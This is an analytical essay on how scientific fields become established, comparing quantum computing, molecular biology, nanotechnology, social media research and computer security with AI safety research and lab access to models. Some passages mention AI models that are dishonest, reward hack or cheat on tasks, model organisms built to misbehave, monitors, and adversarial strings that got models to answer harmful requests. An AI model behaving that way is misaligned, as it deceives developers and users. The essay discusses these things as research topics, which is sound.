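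Molecular biology fits the claim on one reading of its history. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) treats biomedical research as normal science from the time the "central dogma" became its unifying idea. The dogma is Francis Crick's account of how genetic information flows from DNA to proteins. The paper cites his 1970 statement of it, published 32 years after Warren Weaver named the field. But Crick first published the idea in 1958, only 20 years after the naming.

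Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields give the claim less support, since seven had become self-sustaining by year 26. However, agreement on the main problems is a lower standard than the commenter's.

Quantum computing is the most useful of these examples because we can see what produced the agreement. Physicists such as Paul Benioff and Richard Feynman proposed quantum computers in the early 1980s. For more than a decade few people worked on them, and it wasn't clear what anyone would do with one. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Such a machine could break widely used codes, so governments had a reason to pay for the research, and physicists had a definite thing to build.

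Many doubted that a working quantum computer could be built, because quantum states are fragile and errors would ruin a long calculation. In 1995 and 1996 Shor and Andrew Steane published ways of correcting these errors. Researchers could then treat the problem as a set of puzzles in Kuhn's sense, such as how many spare components a machine would need and how reliable each one had to be. Kinniment dated the field's establishment to 1996, two years after Shor's algorithm, and the publication data show a change at about the same time.

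So a demanding field can agree on its goal about 15 years after it begins, with most of that agreement coming in the last two years. This refutes a strict minimum of 30 years, at least for the lower standard, but it doesn't show that anyone can shorten the wait on purpose. Shor's algorithm didn't come from a field-building plan, and a forecaster in 1993 could hardly have known that it was a year away.

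Quantum computing also inherited working paradigms from both quantum physics and computer science. Physicists have disagreed for about a century over what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they still use one another's calculations. Researchers in a field apparently need to agree on its problems and on how to check an answer, but not on its foundations. A paradigm is therefore easier to reach than it sounds, if someone can find a problem whose answers everyone knows how to check.

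### What happens when a star scientist dies

The 30-year claim also depends on founders holding a field's ideas in place until a new generation replaces them. The physicist Max Planck similarly thought that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay and colleagues tested this idea in the life sciences.

They started with 12,935 elite researchers, chosen by criteria such as funding, citations and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The team treated each paper that one of these 452 had led in the last five years of life as the centre of a small subfield. To find other papers on the same subject, a search algorithm compared words and subject keywords, without using citations or collaborations. This gave 3,076 subfields, with about 76 papers each by the year of the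 researcher's death.

One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. The algorithm found 72 papers related to his 1998 *Science* paper on how yeast forms spores. The team then found ten similar papers by stars who were still alive, all published in *Science* the same year, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a leader of about the same age. This matching produced 31,142 control subfields across the whole study. The effect of a death is the change in a dead star's subfields minus the change in the controls over the same years.

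After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the controls. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 15%. Both effects grew over the following years. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by around 5%, too little to distinguish confidently from zero.

The new papers were unusually good. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%, but no more of the least cited ones. The new papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's old competitors. These outsiders worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on other literature, and they usually didn't overturn the star's work.

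Direct obstruction by the stars probably doesn't explain this, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government funding panel and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist. Output by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by about 4% after the deaths of the others, which supports this view.

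This is good evidence that leading scientists can hold back new ideas, but the effect is small compared with a delay of decades. Many of the outsiders were established scientists from other areas, who began arriving within a few years. A field may therefore be able to take up new ideas by recruiting from neighbouring fields, without waiting for its own students to become established.

The study is also limited for our purpose because it covers subfields that already had a paradigm, and it warns against applying the results to sciences with a different structure. A field without a paradigm may have several rival leaders, so an outsider who dislikes one can join another.

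One of the paper's weaker findings suggests that agreement makes it easier for people inside a field to cooperate but harder for outsiders to get in. Among subfields of the most cited stars, output by non-collaborators rose by about 22% after the star's death if the subfield's papers covered a wide range of topics, and by 7% if their topics were close together. Two other measures of coherence showed the same pattern, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so the pattern may not be real.

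### Does AI safety need one paradigm?

Kuhn may be the wrong guide to AI safety. He wrote about the natural sciences, and thought the social sciences and humanities develop differently. One critic in the alignment community says that Kuhn relied mainly on case studies, and that since the 1960s nobody seems to have defined "paradigm" precisely enough to test his account on data.

The same critic points out that Kuhn was mostly interested in fields that aim at discovery. Physicists without a shared framework can disagree about what it means to explain something. People in AI safety want to build an advanced AI that is good for humanity, and they agree far more on this aim than on how to achieve it. Engineers often solve the same problem in several incompatible ways and can still compare the results.

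Researchers need more than a shared aim to know which work is making progress. Alchemists agreed that they wanted to turn other metals into gold, but this didn't help them tell which experiments were bringing them closer. Engineers can compare two bridges because both exist, but nobody can yet compare two ways of aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) because none has been built.

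Shimi accepts that alignment has no paradigm but doubts that it should look for a single one. He considers two candidates. Researchers could agree on a fundamental idea, such as what it means to be an agent, and hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. He objects that fields often need several successive paradigms to answer their deepest questions, which takes decades at best. Researchers could instead agree now on exactly which AI systems to worry about and what good behaviour means, but then they might all spend years on a problem they had described wrongly.

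Shimi proposed a looser arrangement in which some people define the kinds of AI to expect, others define good behaviour, and others look for solutions. Each solution would state which definitions it assumes. One reader replied that this would itself be a sort of paradigm. Another knew of nobody who wanted a single paradigm soon, and Shimi answered that he had heard support for the idea in private conversations.

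Shimi's arrangement would solve part of his original problem, because a newcomer could tell what a paper was for without knowing its author. But it would not let two groups with different definitions build on each other's work, and if Soares is right, that causes most of the lost time.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

A field that doesn't yet have results to convince researchers in related fields may try to win over the public first. Cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, became widely known through Robert Ettinger's 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. A group in California froze the first person in 1967. Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living things, could preserve some cells but not whole human organs, and many thought cryonics discredited their science. In 1982 their professional society changed its rules so that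 it could refuse or expel members who promoted freezing the dead.

Eric Drexler published a technical paper on molecular machines in 1981, but most people learned of the idea from *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book for general readers. His detailed technical book followed in 1992. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that the machines Drexler described could not work, and the two debated it in print in 2003. By then the American government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly on new materials and other nanoscale science rather than on Drexler's programme.

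Muehlhauser thinks the hostility arose partly because both fields focused on popular outreach before they had done much technical work, and partly because their advocates disparaged scientists in the neighbouring fields. But he calls the conflict only "plausibly growth-stunting".

He is right to be cautious, since chemists and cryobiologists may have objected mainly because the ideas looked unworkable. If so, a lack of results could explain both the hostility and the slow growth, and more tactful advocates would have changed little. Clean meat's supporters also courted the press, but they had a prototype to show, so publicity by itself probably doesn't ruin a field.

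Rejection by neighbouring scientists can still serve as a structural feature. We can look up whether the main journals and conferences in neighbouring fields published a field's papers in its tenth year. It's also clear how rejection would slow growth, since a rejected field can't easily recruit students from neighbouring fields or get grants that scientists in those fields review.

AI safety now looks very different from cryonics and Drexler's nanotechnology in this respect. It also attracted publicity early, and some machine learning researchers dismissed its concerns, but safety papers are now common at the main machine learning conferences. Some people in AI safety disparage mainstream machine learning in turn, and one person close to the field has complained that parts of the rationalist community, where much early alignment work began, are becoming more dismissive of mainstream ideas.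 This could cut off that community's theorists from machine learning, but it is unlikely to cut off safety researchers who publish at those conferences.

### Where AI safety stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about what counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a post by two safety researchers, argued that few people were working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals, and probably Sequent, a new organisation. They classed most of the field's other work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, as indirect help.

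One person who replied estimated that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, because they counted research on supervising models, understanding their internals and making them honest. Another asked why ARC's speculative work on interpretability should count when work on current interpretability methods did not. A third thought that if the list excluded most practical research, it should also have excluded DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a judge.

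These people know the field well, and they disagree about its size because they disagree about whether methods for today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. According to the post, the exact boundary doesn't matter much for its argument. But in a field with a settled paradigm, it would be odd for one expert to count a few hundred people where others list a handful of groups.

Another commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because researchers had expected human-level AI to require a deep theory of intelligence, but developers got there with large amounts of computing power and data, guided by trial and error. Someone objected in reply that ARC's theory was meant for exactly these models, and that practical work naturally looks more attractive as the problems get closer.

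Work on current models is more orderly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. It lists unsolved problems including vulnerability to deliberate attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. It expects progress to come from repeated experiments rather than "one clever idea", which sounds a lot like normal science.

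A rough scoring by research area looks like this:

| Research area | Agreement on the problem | Agreement on methods | Agreement on what counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | High | High | Fairly high |
| Training current models to behave well | Fairly high | Fairly high | Partial |
| Interpretability | Fairly high | Partial | Low |
| Detecting and containing misaligned models | Partial | Partial | Partial |
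| Aligning superintelligence | Partial | Low | Low |

Red-teaming scores highest because researchers can count how many attacks succeed, even though they haven't found a reliable defence. Developers mostly train their models with similar methods, but honesty is harder to measure than resistance to attack. Interpretability researchers all have the same models to study, but they disagree about how to tell a correct explanation of a model from one that merely looks right. Researchers who study misalignment can plant bad behaviour in a model and see whether a monitor catches it, but they disagree about how closely planted behaviour resembles what a model might develop by itself.

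AI safety has grown fastest in the areas where researchers agree most. Most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed are about red-teaming, interpretability or alignment training, while only a small group works on theory for superintelligence. We would expect this from Kuhn's account, since a student can finish a puzzle in time for the next conference. But companies also have commercial reasons to pay for research on current models, and we can't separate the two explanations by looking at only one field.

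More papers in these areas may not bring a solution closer. An experiment can follow every accepted method and still fail to measure what researchers think it measures. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) finds that much of the field's progress came in the last four or five years, as it grew and turned to language models, but concludes that the work is very unlikely to be finished in time.

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic. It argues that the fastest route to powerful AI reveals little about how AI works, and that without a science of artificial minds, the chances of aligning systems smarter than humans are poor. But such a science would probably make AI more powerful well before it let anyone solve alignment. If that is right, gaining a paradigm could set AI safety back.

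A field that had a paradigm early can still be a fair comparison for the areas of AI safety that study current models, because those areas have borrowed much of their paradigm from machine learning, as quantum computing did from physics. The theory of aligning superintelligence is more like either quantum computing before 1994 or Drexler's nanotechnology, and we can't yet tell which.

We could check these scores with a test that one alignment researcher has suggested for the whole field. We would take the results from several years ago that researchers now regard as progress and see how many people thought so at the time. In a field with a working paradigm, the two judgements should usually match.

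## Does it matter if researchers need industry's permission to work?

AI safety researchers agree most in the areas that study current models, and private companies own the most capable of these models. A chemist who doubts a rival's result can usually buy the same chemicals and repeat the experiment, but a safety researcher can't buy a copy of the newest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and can use it only on the company's terms.

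### What the labs control

The most valuable thing the labs control is their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Someone who has the weights can watch the model's internal activity, retrain it, or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Researchers want other things from the labs too, and some are easier to replace than others:

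| What researchers need | What they use it for | What they can use without a lab's help |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Studying and altering a model's internals | Open-weight models, which anyone can download but which are usually less capable |
| Unreleased models | Finding dangers before the public can use a model | Nothing |
| Internal records | Checking training data, incidents and the company's own tests | Published reports and whistleblowers |
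| Computing power | Training models and repeating experiments | University clusters and rented machines, usually on a smaller scale |
| Jobs | Earning a living | Universities, nonprofits and governments |

Outside evaluators usually get much less than a model's weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. White-box access adds the rest, including the ability to retrain the model.

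Most evaluators have black-box access, little technical information and a few days to work. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can easily miss a dangerous ability under those conditions, because a model that refuses a task or does badly at it may still be capable of it. Companies have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets and staff have to supervise the tests. But Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks as other industries do, with measures such as temporary accounts and rooms where auditors read documents under supervision.

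### What outsiders can do anyway

A lot of safety research needs no permission because it uses open-weight models. Researchers can look for the parts of a model that represent a concept, plant bad behaviour and try to detect it, or compare training methods. Some results carry over to closed models. In 2023 a group led from Carnegie Mellon University used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked most of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the group could reach only through its public interface. They rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, but researchers could learn that only by testing them on it.

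The 2026 classification of conference papers is consistent with this. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 73% are about interpretability, alignment training, red-teaming or robustness to attack, all of which researchers can study on open-weight models. Only 55 are about testing for dangerous abilities, 53 about monitoring and 9 about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). The newest models and the companies' internal systems matter more for these three topics.

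Access can't be the whole explanation, because only 5 papers are about model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave), even though open-weight models are well suited to that work. These topics are also newer than robustness, and people who work on them often publish outside conferences.

### Whose names are on the papers

The same classification gives some direct evidence of dependence on the labs. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most safety papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If we count every paper with at least one author from an organisation, the companies rank highest, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

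DeepMind staff co-authored 65 papers that someone else led. That number is partly due to the classification's rules. A fellowship counted as the lead even when it appeared only in the acknowledgements, and Mila sometimes counted as the lead on papers its members had only helped with. The rules were stricter for companies. Still, lab staff clearly help with many papers besides their own.

However, the three companies' totals add up to only 232 papers, or 10% of the safety papers at these conferences, so roughly nine in ten have no author from any of the three. The companies' true share is lower if some papers have authors from two of them, and perhaps a percentage point higher if we allow for links that the search missed.

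That is much less dependence than the ranking suggests, but authorship is only one form of it. Many of the other papers study models that Meta, Google or Alibaba chose to release. A company can't take back weights people have already downloaded, so this permission is safer than permission that depends on an account the company can close. But the company can stop releasing new models, and research on the old ones would gradually become less relevant.

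### Social media research

People who study social media have faced the same problem for longer. The platforms hold the data on what users see and do, and only they can run experiments on a whole network. As early as 2009, some of the founders of computational social science, which uses large data sets to study society, warned of a future in which a privileged few would work on private data and publish papers nobody else could check.

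The best-known attempt at a solution began in 2020, when Meta agreed to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram on that year's American election with 17 outside academics. In one experiment, consenting users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. Meta paid for the project, and only its employees could handle the raw data. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what went into the papers.

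The first four papers came out in July 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, the results showed that the changes had large effects on what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but didn't shift their political attitudes.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watched the project as an independent observer and published his assessment, "Independence by permission", alongside the papers. He found that Meta mostly kept its promises, according to the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. Munger quotes him in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* as saying that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But Wagner argued that nobody should use the project as a model, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

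One of his examples shows how a company can influence honest research. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show only small effects, and pushed to finish those papers first. Even if all the results were correct, the public would hear the reassuring ones first.

Meta's control of the platform caused a second problem, because outside researchers can't stop a company from changing its platform while they study it. In 2024 another group pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to reduce misinformation. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

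Companies can also withdraw permission. Twitter, now X, stopped giving researchers free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them had used to follow public posts.

Social media research kept growing anyway. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The number of papers rose over time, and from 2020 so did the proportion with ties to industry. Almost half of the papers (49%) had ties, meaning that at least one author had recently worked for, been funded by or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have discovered a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of all the papers, or about two in five of those with ties.

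Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties of their own, so a newcomer could work independently. But the tenth of authors with the most ties accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost all of the field's leading authors, those with six or more papers in these journals, had a tie.

The ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by a platform's design. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers, though each received about half as many citations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who already studied what the companies preferred. The difference may not matter much for forecasting which questions the field will answer, because either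 process adds more researchers to the topics companies prefer.

### Computer security

Outsiders had more success in computer security. In the early 1990s, software companies often ignored people who privately reported flaws in their products. Some began publishing the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Publication embarrassed the companies into fixing the flaws, but it also helped criminals.

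The compromise was for researchers to tell the company about a flaw first and publish it after a deadline. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates such reports, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has used 90 days since 2014. Ignoring a report doesn't stop publication and only leaves the company less time to prepare a fix.

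The law was a bigger obstacle. A 1998 US copyright law made it illegal to break digital locks, with only a narrow exception for security testing. In 2001 a music industry group threatened the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten over a paper on defeating its copy protection. He withdrew the paper from one conference but presented it at another that summer. In 2008 Boston's transport authority got a court order to stop three students from giving a talk about flaws in its fare cards. The government gave good-faith security researchers a broader exemption from the copyright law in 2015, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law.

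Meanwhile, companies started to pay for the same work. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995. Mozilla started a similar bug bounty in 2004, Google in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013, and the Pentagon ran its first in 2016. By then, finding flaws in other people's products was an ordinary career. These programmes usually list the systems that outsiders may test, and many also promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules.

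Security researchers could buy a program and test it on their own computers, so a company could threaten to sue them but couldn't prevent the experiment. Researchers studying social media needed data that the companies kept on their own servers and could refuse to share.

The companies' interests also differed. A browser company gains when outsiders report a flaw early, because criminals may otherwise find it first. A platform gains much less from learning that its design makes people angrier.

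Whether AI safety researchers need a company's permission depends on the model they want to study. Someone with an open-weight model can study it without asking, like a security researcher who has bought a program. Someone who wants to study an unreleased model must ask the company, like an academic asking Meta for data. Closed models that anyone can use through a company's servers fall in between. In 2024 American copyright officials refused to extend the security exemption from the law on digital locks to people who test generative AI for bias and other problems. They reasoned that the main obstacle for these researchers was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

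The companies' interests are also mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered money to outsiders who can get past their models' safeguards, because criminals look for the same methods. A finding that a model secretly pursues its own goals would also be useful to its developer, but it might delay a release worth billions of dollars. So we should expect red-teamers to get legal protection and rewards, as security researchers did, sooner than outsiders get access to unreleased models.

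### More people, fewer questions

Needing industry's help can increase a field's headcount, because companies that want to control research on their products can create many jobs. But these companies can also influence what the people in those jobs study.

Company hiring can increase or reduce the number of researchers studying questions that companies would rather avoid, depending on where the recruits come from. In a hypothetical field of 100 independent researchers, half study such questions. Companies then create 100 jobs, and 10% of the people they hire study these questions. If all the recruits are new to the field, it doubles in size and the number of people studying these questions rises from 50 to 60, though their share falls from 50% to 30%. If half the recruits are former independents, and half of those had been studying these questions, the field grows to 150 people but the number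 studying them falls to 35.

A reader of Snodin's report made a related objection to his and Kinniment's definition of a self-sustaining field. Several companies might fund a field heavily to influence its researchers, perhaps to avoid regulation. The field wouldn't depend on any one funder, so it could meet the definition, but it might do less good than if it had relied on a few donors who wanted the problem solved.

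This is a good objection to treating self-sustenance as the goal, but a weaker one to the waiting times, since a field that industry influences can still be large and lasting. It also means we should count five companies that would all lose from the same finding as closer to one funder than to five. The same applies to foundations that hold shares in the same labs.

One reply is that the labs supply access that nobody else can. A commenter on Transformer, a newsletter about AI, wrote that the labs have the resources and model access to do safety research most effectively. That is surely true of work on unreleased models. Research that a lab influences may well be better than no research, as Wagner's verdict on the Meta studies suggests.

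But the reply doesn't solve the problem, because the company that grants access has an interest in the results. The same commenter worried that labs would publish selectively to protect their reputations. Access that a company can't refuse or withdraw would be a better answer.

### Access in late 2026

Governments have begun to seek access themselves. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies would let the government examine models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By its own terms, the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

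Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is left-leaning and often criticizes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view. By October the government still hadn't published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders couldn't be sure which models it covered.

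A secret arrangement between companies and a security agency does little for most safety researchers, who can't apply to take part or check the results. It may create government jobs in testing, so headcount could rise while the evidence available to everyone else stays the same.

Outside auditors may get more access. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each promised the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026. But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

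It is also unclear who can do these audits and be independent of the labs. METR, a nonprofit that tests models and helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, says it takes no money from frontier labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics still consider it too close to them, partly because people move between the labs and the organisations that evaluate them. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to testing its models. Both sides have a point, and social media research had the same problem, since its most experienced people also had the most ties to industry.

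Laws could make access less dependent on companies' goodwill, but most existing ones don't. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. These laws should help more with the shortage of internal records than with access to models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by calling for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but it doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues think it could mean anything from black-box to white-box access, depending on which of the code's standards applies. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits, complaining that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow.

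The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors in the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, presents it as a way to stop the industry from policing itself. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations instead. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed.

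That would still be quick compared with the earlier fields. Security researchers waited 22 years from the start of Bugtraq to the 2015 exemption. Social media researchers waited 16 years from the 2009 warning until October 2025, when European rules began letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. If AI safety researchers waited as long, counting from 2016, they would get comparable rights between 2032 and 2038, though two cases with loosely chosen starting dates can't provide a base rate. The SAFE AI Act could put evaluators inside the labs by the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it soon. But they would work for the government, and a university researcher who wanted to repeat their tests would presumably still need the company's permission.

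## Does it matter how quickly a field learns from experiment?

Researchers with access to a model still have to wait for results. They can find out in a few seconds whether a string of characters makes a chatbot answer a harmful request, but it may take ten years to find out whether today's training methods will work on the models of 2036.

Quick experimental results help a field grow, most obviously because people find their mistakes sooner. A method that needs ten rounds of trial and error takes ten weeks if each round lasts a week, and 20 years if each lasts two years. Findings also accumulate faster, since nobody can safely build on one until someone has tested it.

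Newcomers also benefit from fast experiments. Suppose each experiment has a 1 in 5 chance of producing a result worth publishing. A doctoral student with time for ten experiments has an 89% chance of at least one success, while a student with time for only two has a 36% chance. In a slower field, employers have to judge people by how clever they sound or who taught them, and able people without connections may go elsewhere.

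But fast feedback can also shrink a field. After two chemists announced cold fusion in March 1989, laboratories around the world were trying to repeat the experiment within weeks, and most physicists had lost interest by the end of the year. So we should expect a field with quick experiments to succeed or fail sooner.

The speed of feedback is a structural feature that is fairly easy to judge early. We can find out how long a typical experiment took in a field's fifth year, and whether other people got the same results, without knowing what became of the field.

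### Equipment before agreement

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins proposed a theory of why some sciences move so fast. Since about the 17th century, natural scientists have made discoveries quickly and mostly agreed about them afterwards, while social scientists have done much less of either. Collins argued that observation and experiment can't explain the change, because people were doing empirical research on nature before then.

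His explanation was that scientists inherit instruments and techniques, tinker with them, and produce new phenomena to study. Each modified instrument is the starting point for the next one. Galileo, for example, heard about a Dutch spyglass in 1609, built stronger versions, and had found four moons of Jupiter by January 1610.

Collins thought that rapid discovery leads to agreement, because scientists gain more prestige from making the next discovery than from arguing about the last one, so most of them move on. Kuhn thought roughly the reverse, that scientists need a shared paradigm before they have puzzles to solve. If Collins is right, a field can start growing quickly without settling its foundations, provided its members have something to tinker with.

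He thought social scientists had no such equipment. He denied that their main problem was a lack of data, a failure to follow scientific method, or the political controversy around their subjects. He thought they might one day get suitable equipment from the close study of small social interactions, or from artificial intelligence. Social media platforms have since given them something close to such equipment, but the companies that run the platforms own it and decide who can use it.

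Mathematics is hard for this theory to explain, because mathematicians agreed about proofs for centuries with little more than pen and paper. Notation and methods of proof could count as research technology, since people also inherit and modify them, but then almost every scholarly field has a research technology and the theory explains much less.

Psychologists have been able to get feedback quickly, but much of it was misleading. They have had laboratories since the 19th century and can run many experiments in an afternoon. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology experiments. Only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

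AI safety researchers have plenty of equipment in Collins's sense. They share and constantly modify open-weight models, sets of test questions, and software for reading a model's internal activity. This may help explain how the number of conference papers grew so fast while researchers still disagreed about the basic problem. It doesn't show how many of the papers' findings would hold up in a repeat of the psychology exercise.

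### Something to test

Snodin and Kinniment judged eight technology fields to be self-sustaining, and all eight had an early prototype by the time they reached that point. Molecular nanotechnology and SENS still had none in 2020.

Snodin defines a prototype as a physical device that people made to progress towards the technology and that does at least part of what the finished version should do. This is a low standard, so an early fusion reactor counts even if it produces far fewer reactions than a power station would need. Such a device still gives researchers something to measure and improve.

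Early prototypes were also the only factor that first appeared between a field's origin and its establishment in all eight cases. On average, a factor first appeared in that period 44% of the time. If every factor had a 44% chance in every field, the chance of a particular factor doing so in all eight would be

0.44⁸ ≈ 0.0014

With 29 factors, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one of them did. But this makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody can build a prototype before a field's origin, while many of the other factors, such as available researchers in neighbouring fields, can appear earlier.

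Some of the establishment years also depend on the prototypes. For solid-state batteries, genetic circuits and clean meat, a working example was the main reason for choosing the year, so we would expect these fields to have had a prototype when they became established.

Snodin also ran regressions that used the factors in one year to predict whether a field would become established some years later. Prototypes still had some predictive value about ten years ahead, which is harder to explain by how the pair picked the dates. He considers this very weak evidence, which seems right given 29 factors and eight cases of a field becoming established.

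He also warns that the two fields that failed may have been unusually ambitious, so the lack of a prototype may only mean that the goal was still far out of reach. That could explain both why nobody had built anything and why few people had joined.

Two failures aren't enough to rule this out. But fusion, AI and quantum computing also had very distant goals, and researchers in each field built something that partly met its goal before the field became self-sustaining. A distant goal therefore doesn't prevent growth if researchers can achieve part of it early.

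DNA nanotechnology and Drexler's programme are useful to compare because both date from the early 1980s and aimed to build structures at the scale of molecules. Ned Seeman spent about 20 years discovering techniques and shapes that worked, though Snodin and Kinniment describe his results as impressive but not practically useful. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough to make structures such as DNA walkers, which move along a track, and many new groups joined the field. Drexler's supporters had designs and calculations, but a student who wanted to build part of one of his machines had far less to start from. We can't tell from this comparison whether Drexler's field lacked experiments because it chose the wrong first steps or because no feasible first steps existed.

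New equipment often arrived long before a field took off, as Collins would expect. In five of the eight established fields, a relevant advance in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established. Genetic circuits became established in only five years, but its researchers used methods for handling DNA that biologists had been improving since the 1970s. Its speed is therefore poor evidence of how fast a field can grow if it has to develop its own tools. AI safety is closer to genetic circuits in this respect, because it adopted models, software and hardware that others had spent decades developing.

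### Ten years on one side effect

A field can get stuck for a long time even when its experiments are short. In the early 1990s, researchers had a strong first result in delivering messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. They could also make plenty of it, thanks to PCR, a method from the 1980s for copying DNA. In the mid-1990s, they found that the injections could kill animals.

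Many people concluded that the field was a dead end and not worth funding, especially since DNA treatments looked more promising. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman kept working on the problem for around a decade. In 2005 they published a way to avoid the extreme inflammation, and companies became interested.

An injection that causes severe inflammation usually does so within days, so finding out whether an idea had failed can't have taken most of that decade. Working out why the body reacted as it did was harder, and few people were willing to fund the attempt. Fast feedback may even have lengthened the delay by quickly driving away the money and people the field needed. More groups might have found the answer sooner, though we can't know by how much.

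Fixing one safety problem turned a stalled field into a thriving one, which is encouraging for AI safety. But nobody could sell an RNA vaccine until someone had dealt with the inflammation, so everyone who wanted the technology needed the fix. AI companies already sell models that are sometimes dishonest or cheat on their tasks. They have reasons to reduce these faults, but they don't have to fix them before selling the models, so a safety problem in AI won't necessarily attract the same effort.

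The side effects also appeared in animals before the treatment reached large numbers of people. AI safety researchers can similarly find some dangers, but not others, before a system is widely used.

### Fast tests and missing tests

Researchers can often get answers about existing models within hours or days. They can try thousands of attacks on a chatbot, or retrain a small open-weight model and measure whether it has become more honest. They also build "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models made to misbehave on purpose, to test whether they can produce a certain kind of misbehaviour, how easily, and whether a proposed remedy removes it. Misbehaviour that is very easy to produce will probably also arise by accident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, on the value of these models as "a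 testing ground for iteration".

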